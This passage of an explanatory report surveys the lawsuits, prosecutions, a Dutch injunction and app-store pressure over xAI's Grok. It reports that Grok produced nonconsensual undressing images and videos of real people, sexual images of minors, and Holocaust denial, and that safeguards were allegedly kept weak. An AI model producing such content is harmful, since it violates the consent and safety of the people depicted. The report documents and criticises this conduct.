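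Canada's privacy commissioner declared the complaint well founded but not resolved. PIPEDA, the federal privacy law for businesses, gives him a year from his report to ask the Federal Court for a binding order, but the court would examine the matter afresh and might take a long time. His office found in April 2019 that Facebook had broken the law in the Cambridge Analytica affair, and an appeal court agreed only in September 2024.

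The Canadian government has promised to modernize the privacy law. The day before Dufresne published his findings, it also introduced a bill with new safety requirements for social media and AI chatbots.

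## Prosecutors, lawsuits and app stores

French prosecutors are pursuing Musk himself as well as his companies. A conviction could mean prison, which no regulator can impose, but the case has not restricted Grok so far. A civil judge in Amsterdam has restricted it, barring Grok from generating images that undress people who live in the Netherlands. Apple and Google could do more damage than either case by removing Grok from their app stores.

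### The French criminal case

*Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X* (Morales, 2026) reports that the case began in early 2025, a year before the surge of sexualized images, after members of parliament complained about X. Prosecutors suspected the company of manipulating its algorithms and fraudulently extracting data. French lawmakers wrote the relevant offenses mainly to target hackers, so applying them to a social network's handling of its own software would be unusual. Musk denied the accusations in July 2025 and called the investigation politically motivated.

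Prosecutors widened the case in November 2025, after Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been for disinfection. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France. On 2 January 2026 two members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Eric Bothorel, reported Grok's sexual deepfakes, and prosecutors added those to the case. The maximum penalty for the deepfake offense is two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*.

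On 3 February, French police searched X's Paris office with Europol, the EU's police agency, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, for questioning on 20 April. Musk did not appear, and the prosecutor's office said his absence would not stop the investigation.

On 7 May the Paris prosecutor's office handed the case to investigating judges, who lead the most serious and complex criminal inquiries in France. It asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp, xAI and xAI's holding company under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The judges can do this only if they have serious or consistent evidence that a suspect took part in an offense. Being placed under formal investigation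 is not a conviction, and the judges can still drop the case. If a suspect ignores their summons, they can issue a warrant that has the same effect as formal investigation, so Musk cannot block the case by staying in the United States.

There is no public sign that the judges have granted the request. In a book due out on 2 September, Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, was still calling for Musk's formal investigation (Noude, 2026, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*). The book may help Musk's lawyers argue that the case is political.

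### What a French court could do

The fines would be small. French courts can fine a company up to five times the maximum for an individual, so the individual maximum given above for the deepfake offense becomes €300,000 for a company. Even for distributing child sexual abuse images as an organized group, a company faces at most €2.5 million. The European Commission could fine X hundreds of times as much.

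For some offenses, including those involving child sexual abuse images, a court can also ban a convicted company from the activity in which it committed the crime. Once a company is under formal investigation, an investigating judge can impose some restrictions and require it to deposit money as security.

A conviction would be hard to get. A French company is criminally liable only for what its governing bodies or representatives did on its behalf, and complicity requires that those people knowingly helped commit the offence. Prosecutors would have to show what particular managers knew and decided, so Musk's own role matters to the case against the companies too.

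The closest precedent is the arrest of Pavel Durov, founder of the messaging service Telegram, near Paris in August 2024. French judges placed him under formal investigation over crimes committed by Telegram's users, set bail at €5 million and barred him from leaving France for months. Telegram stayed available in France throughout and soon began sharing more data about suspects with the authorities. Musk can avoid a similar arrest by staying out of the EU, where other member states would normally carry out a French arrest warrant. The US government is very unlikely to hand him over.

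In August 2026, *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (Godard, 2026) relayed unconfirmed reports that French magistrates were considering treating X as a co-author of its users' offenses, which could in theory lead to the network being blocked. European law normally protects a network from liability for what its users post if it plays no active part. This protection is hard to apply to Grok's images because Grok's own account posted them. Even if judges treated X as a co-author, they would have to justify blocking all of X when they could forbid one feature.

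### The Dutch order against undressing

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, took xAI, X Corp and XIUC to court in Amsterdam. It served its summonses on 24 February and won a preliminary injunction on 26 March. No regulator in Britain or the EU has restricted Grok's images in the eleven months since the scandal.

The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) shows that the two sides agreed on the aim of preventing nonconsensual nude images and child sexual abuse material, and that the companies said they already did so. On 6 March their lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok still allowed either. Three days later Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real man, and Grok produced a video of him undressing and did not check whether he had consented.

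The companies replied that Grok inside X refused the same prompts when they tried them, but this did not convince the judge, E.A. Messer. The companies had also argued that nobody could guarantee 100% compliance, which contradicted their claim that Grok could not produce such images. They had understandably not tested prompts that mentioned children's ages, because such prompts are prohibited, but this left them without evidence for their claim.

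The companies also argued that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. Messer could grant an injunction without deciding who was liable, because xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images.

The order has three main parts:

- xAI may not create or distribute sexual images that wholly or partly undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent.
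- xAI may not produce or offer images in the Netherlands that count as child pornography under Dutch law.
- X Corp and XIUC may not offer Grok on X while Grok violates these prohibitions. For X Corp, only the first prohibition counts.

Each company also had to confirm in writing how it was complying. The penalty is €100,000 for each day of violation, and the judge capped it at €10 million for each of the three companies. The total could reach €30 million (about $34 million), or less than 0.2% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Some summaries, including the one by the European Audiovisual Observatory, mention only one cap.

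The ban on "partly" undressing people probably covers many bikini edits, which the EU's new nudification ban doesn't cover. The third part of the order is the closest any European authority has come to shutting Grok out of a market, although it would affect only Grok inside X and only while a violation lasted.

The foundation Offlimits (2026) argues that the order in effect bars xAI from offering the undressing function anywhere in the world, because Grok does not check where the person in a picture lives. Messer did not order a worldwide ban, and the first prohibition protects only people living in the Netherlands. But xAI would find it hard to obey without refusing such edits for everyone, because Grok cannot determine from a face where somebody lives.

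The order took effect immediately, and an appeal would not suspend it. No appeal or penalty payment has become public, though either could have happened without publicity. NBC News and Wired found more sexualized images on Grok in April and June, but those images would violate the first prohibition only if the people in them lived in the Netherlands. Messer's ruling is provisional, and a court could reach a different conclusion after a full trial.

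A Dutch judge ordered two SpaceX subsidiaries to stop offering Grok on X under certain conditions. SpaceX submitted its draft prospectus four days later, but its warning about market access did not name the case.

### Jess Asato's case in Britain

On 3 June the Labour MP Jess Asato sued xAI over fake sexualized images of her, claiming misuse of private information. English courts ask whether a claimant could reasonably expect the information to stay private and, if so, whether the claimant's privacy outweighs the defendant's freedom of expression. xAI could argue that an invented body reveals nothing private about Asato. That argument may fail, because English judges have accepted that false information can be private too.

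The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Asato could win damages and perhaps an order barring further images of her, but her case alone would not take Grok's image editor off the British market. A win would make it easier for other people to bring similar claims, and many small awards could eventually cost xAI more than a single large one.

### American states and cities

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating on 14 January whether xAI had broken state law, and soon demanded that it stop producing the images. On 23 January, 35 state attorneys general called on xAI to stop Grok from making sexual deepfakes. Their letter was not binding, but it may make it harder for xAI to claim later that it was unaware of the problem.

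California has apparently not sued. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the two cases filed on 23 November as the first state lawsuits against SpaceX. Both rely on consumer protection law (Chen, 2026, *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*). Virginia argues that SpaceX falsely assured people with X accounts that their data and images would be safe (Virginia Attorney General's Office, *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*).

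Suing over what SpaceX promised and how it designed Grok may help the states avoid Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects online services from liability for content that somebody else provides. Courts have not settled whether the law protects a company whose own AI creates the content.

The states' allegations are also more specific than those of earlier critics. According to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), a summary of a Wired report, the states say the companies deliberately kept safeguards weak to attract users to a product that lagged behind its rivals. They cite safety instructions to assume good faith, which also said that the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. They also say xAI sent tens of thousands of incomplete reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material,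 which could not act on 90% of them.

SpaceX responded that users who generated prohibited content had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to get around its safeguards, according to Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026). That is true of some users. In July, xAI sued a user it accused of doing this, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). But it is a poor explanation for what happened in January, when people could often get Grok to show a stranger in a bikini simply by asking. The explanation will be even weaker if the states can prove their claims about the safety instructions.

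Virginia and Oregon want penalties and court orders to stop the alleged practices, according to Focal News' *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's xAI and X Over Grok's Sexualized Deepfakes* (2026). Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each willful violation and Oregon up to $25,000. If a court counted each of a million misled Virginians as a separate violation, the maximum in Virginia would be $2.5 billion. Judges rarely impose penalties nearly that large, but how they count violations could affect the total more than the amount per violation.

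Baltimore had made a similar argument in March, when it sued xAI, X and SpaceX for deceptive practices. The city wants the maximum penalties, restitution for consumers and court-ordered changes to Grok's design and marketing, according to Particle.news' *Dutch Court Orders Grok to Halt Nonconsensual Nude Images*. No court appears to have ruled on the merits in any of these three cases.

Court orders in the three cases could force xAI to disable or redesign a feature, as Minnesota's law already does. Such orders might change Grok nationally if xAI found it easier to run one version than to adjust it for each place. None of the plaintiffs is known to be asking for xAI to withdraw Grok from the state or city altogether.

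### Lawsuits by victims

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January. She had reported that Grok users were making sexualized images of her, including one based on a photograph from her childhood. She argues that xAI designed an unreasonably dangerous product. xAI responded by suing her in Texas, where its terms of service require users to bring claims. Her case could win her damages and an order protecting her pictures, but it is unlikely to change what Grok does for everyone else.

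Other victims filed a proposed class action later in January. In a class action, a few people can sue on behalf of many if a judge agrees that their claims have enough in common. xAI can argue that these claims don't, because each picture involves a different person, prompt and degree of nudity. The plaintiffs can answer that all the images came from the same design decisions. If the plaintiffs win on this point, the sums at stake could be large, but the suit mainly threatens xAI's finances, not its access to markets.

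Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in California on 16 March, after a Grok user turned pictures of them into child sexual abuse images. They want damages and an immediate order stopping Grok from producing such images. Their case is stronger than most because the law is much stricter about children. Federal law lets victims of many child sexual exploitation offenses claim at least $150,000 each, but the teenagers would have to show that xAI itself, and not only its user, committed an offense.

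In August, a victim of child sexual abuse accused xAI of training its AI on images of that abuse, according to Jonniaux (2026) in *Pédocriminalité : cette plainte pourrait forcer Elon Musk à détruire Grok*. Better filters would not resolve this claim, because it concerns how the model was trained, not what users can get out of it. As the article's title suggests, a victory could force xAI to destroy Grok.

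There is some precedent for that. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies, including the photo app maker Everalbum in 2021, delete algorithms they had built with improperly obtained data. But Everalbum settled, and its product was far smaller than Grok. The plaintiff would first have to prove that the images were in Grok's training data, and xAI could then propose retraining the affected model instead of withdrawing the product. Grok is very unlikely to be destroyed, but if it were, xAI would lose every market at once.

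No court appears to have decided in any of these private suits whether xAI is liable.

### Apple and Google as gatekeepers

In January three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ben Ray Luján and Ed Markey, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. On 15 January a campaign called Get Grok Gone delivered letters with the same demand. The senators and the campaigners said the apps broke the stores' rules.

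They had a good case under both stores' rules. Apple forbids "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and requires apps with user-generated content to filter objectionable posts. Google bans apps that claim to undress people, even as a joke. X and Grok did not make that claim, but both stores also prohibit content that sexually exploits children.

Apple and Google can act faster than a regulator because the only authority they need to remove an app is their contract with its developer. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Apple gave the social network Parler 24 hours to improve its moderation, then removed its app. In November 2018, Apple removed the blogging service Tumblr's app over child sexual abuse material. Within three weeks, Tumblr announced a ban on nearly all adult content, and its app returned before the end of the year.

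App stores can remove an app in one country or in all of them, but removal restricts access less than a block does. People who already have the app can usually keep using it, although they stop receiving updates, and over time the old versions would stop working properly. Android users can install apps from elsewhere, and both X and Grok work in a web browser. xAI would mainly lose new users and convenient payments.

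Neither company is known to have removed X or Grok. They may have pressed xAI privately to make changes, as app stores often do, but they did not publicly explain at the time why they left both apps up.

Apple and Google both had reasons to hesitate. X and xAI had sued Apple in August 2025, accusing it of favoring ChatGPT in its App Store, and Musk's lawyers would surely have used a removal as further evidence. Google competes with Grok through Gemini and has been a SpaceX shareholder since 2015. X's 14 January announcement of new restrictions gave both companies an easy reason to wait.

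The European Commission has since increased pressure on the stores, questioning them about nudification apps in December. They could respond by removing small, specialized apps and keeping Grok. If they did act against Grok, xAI would probably change it within days, because the company would lose new customers in many countries at once and could not count on a court to restore the app quickly.
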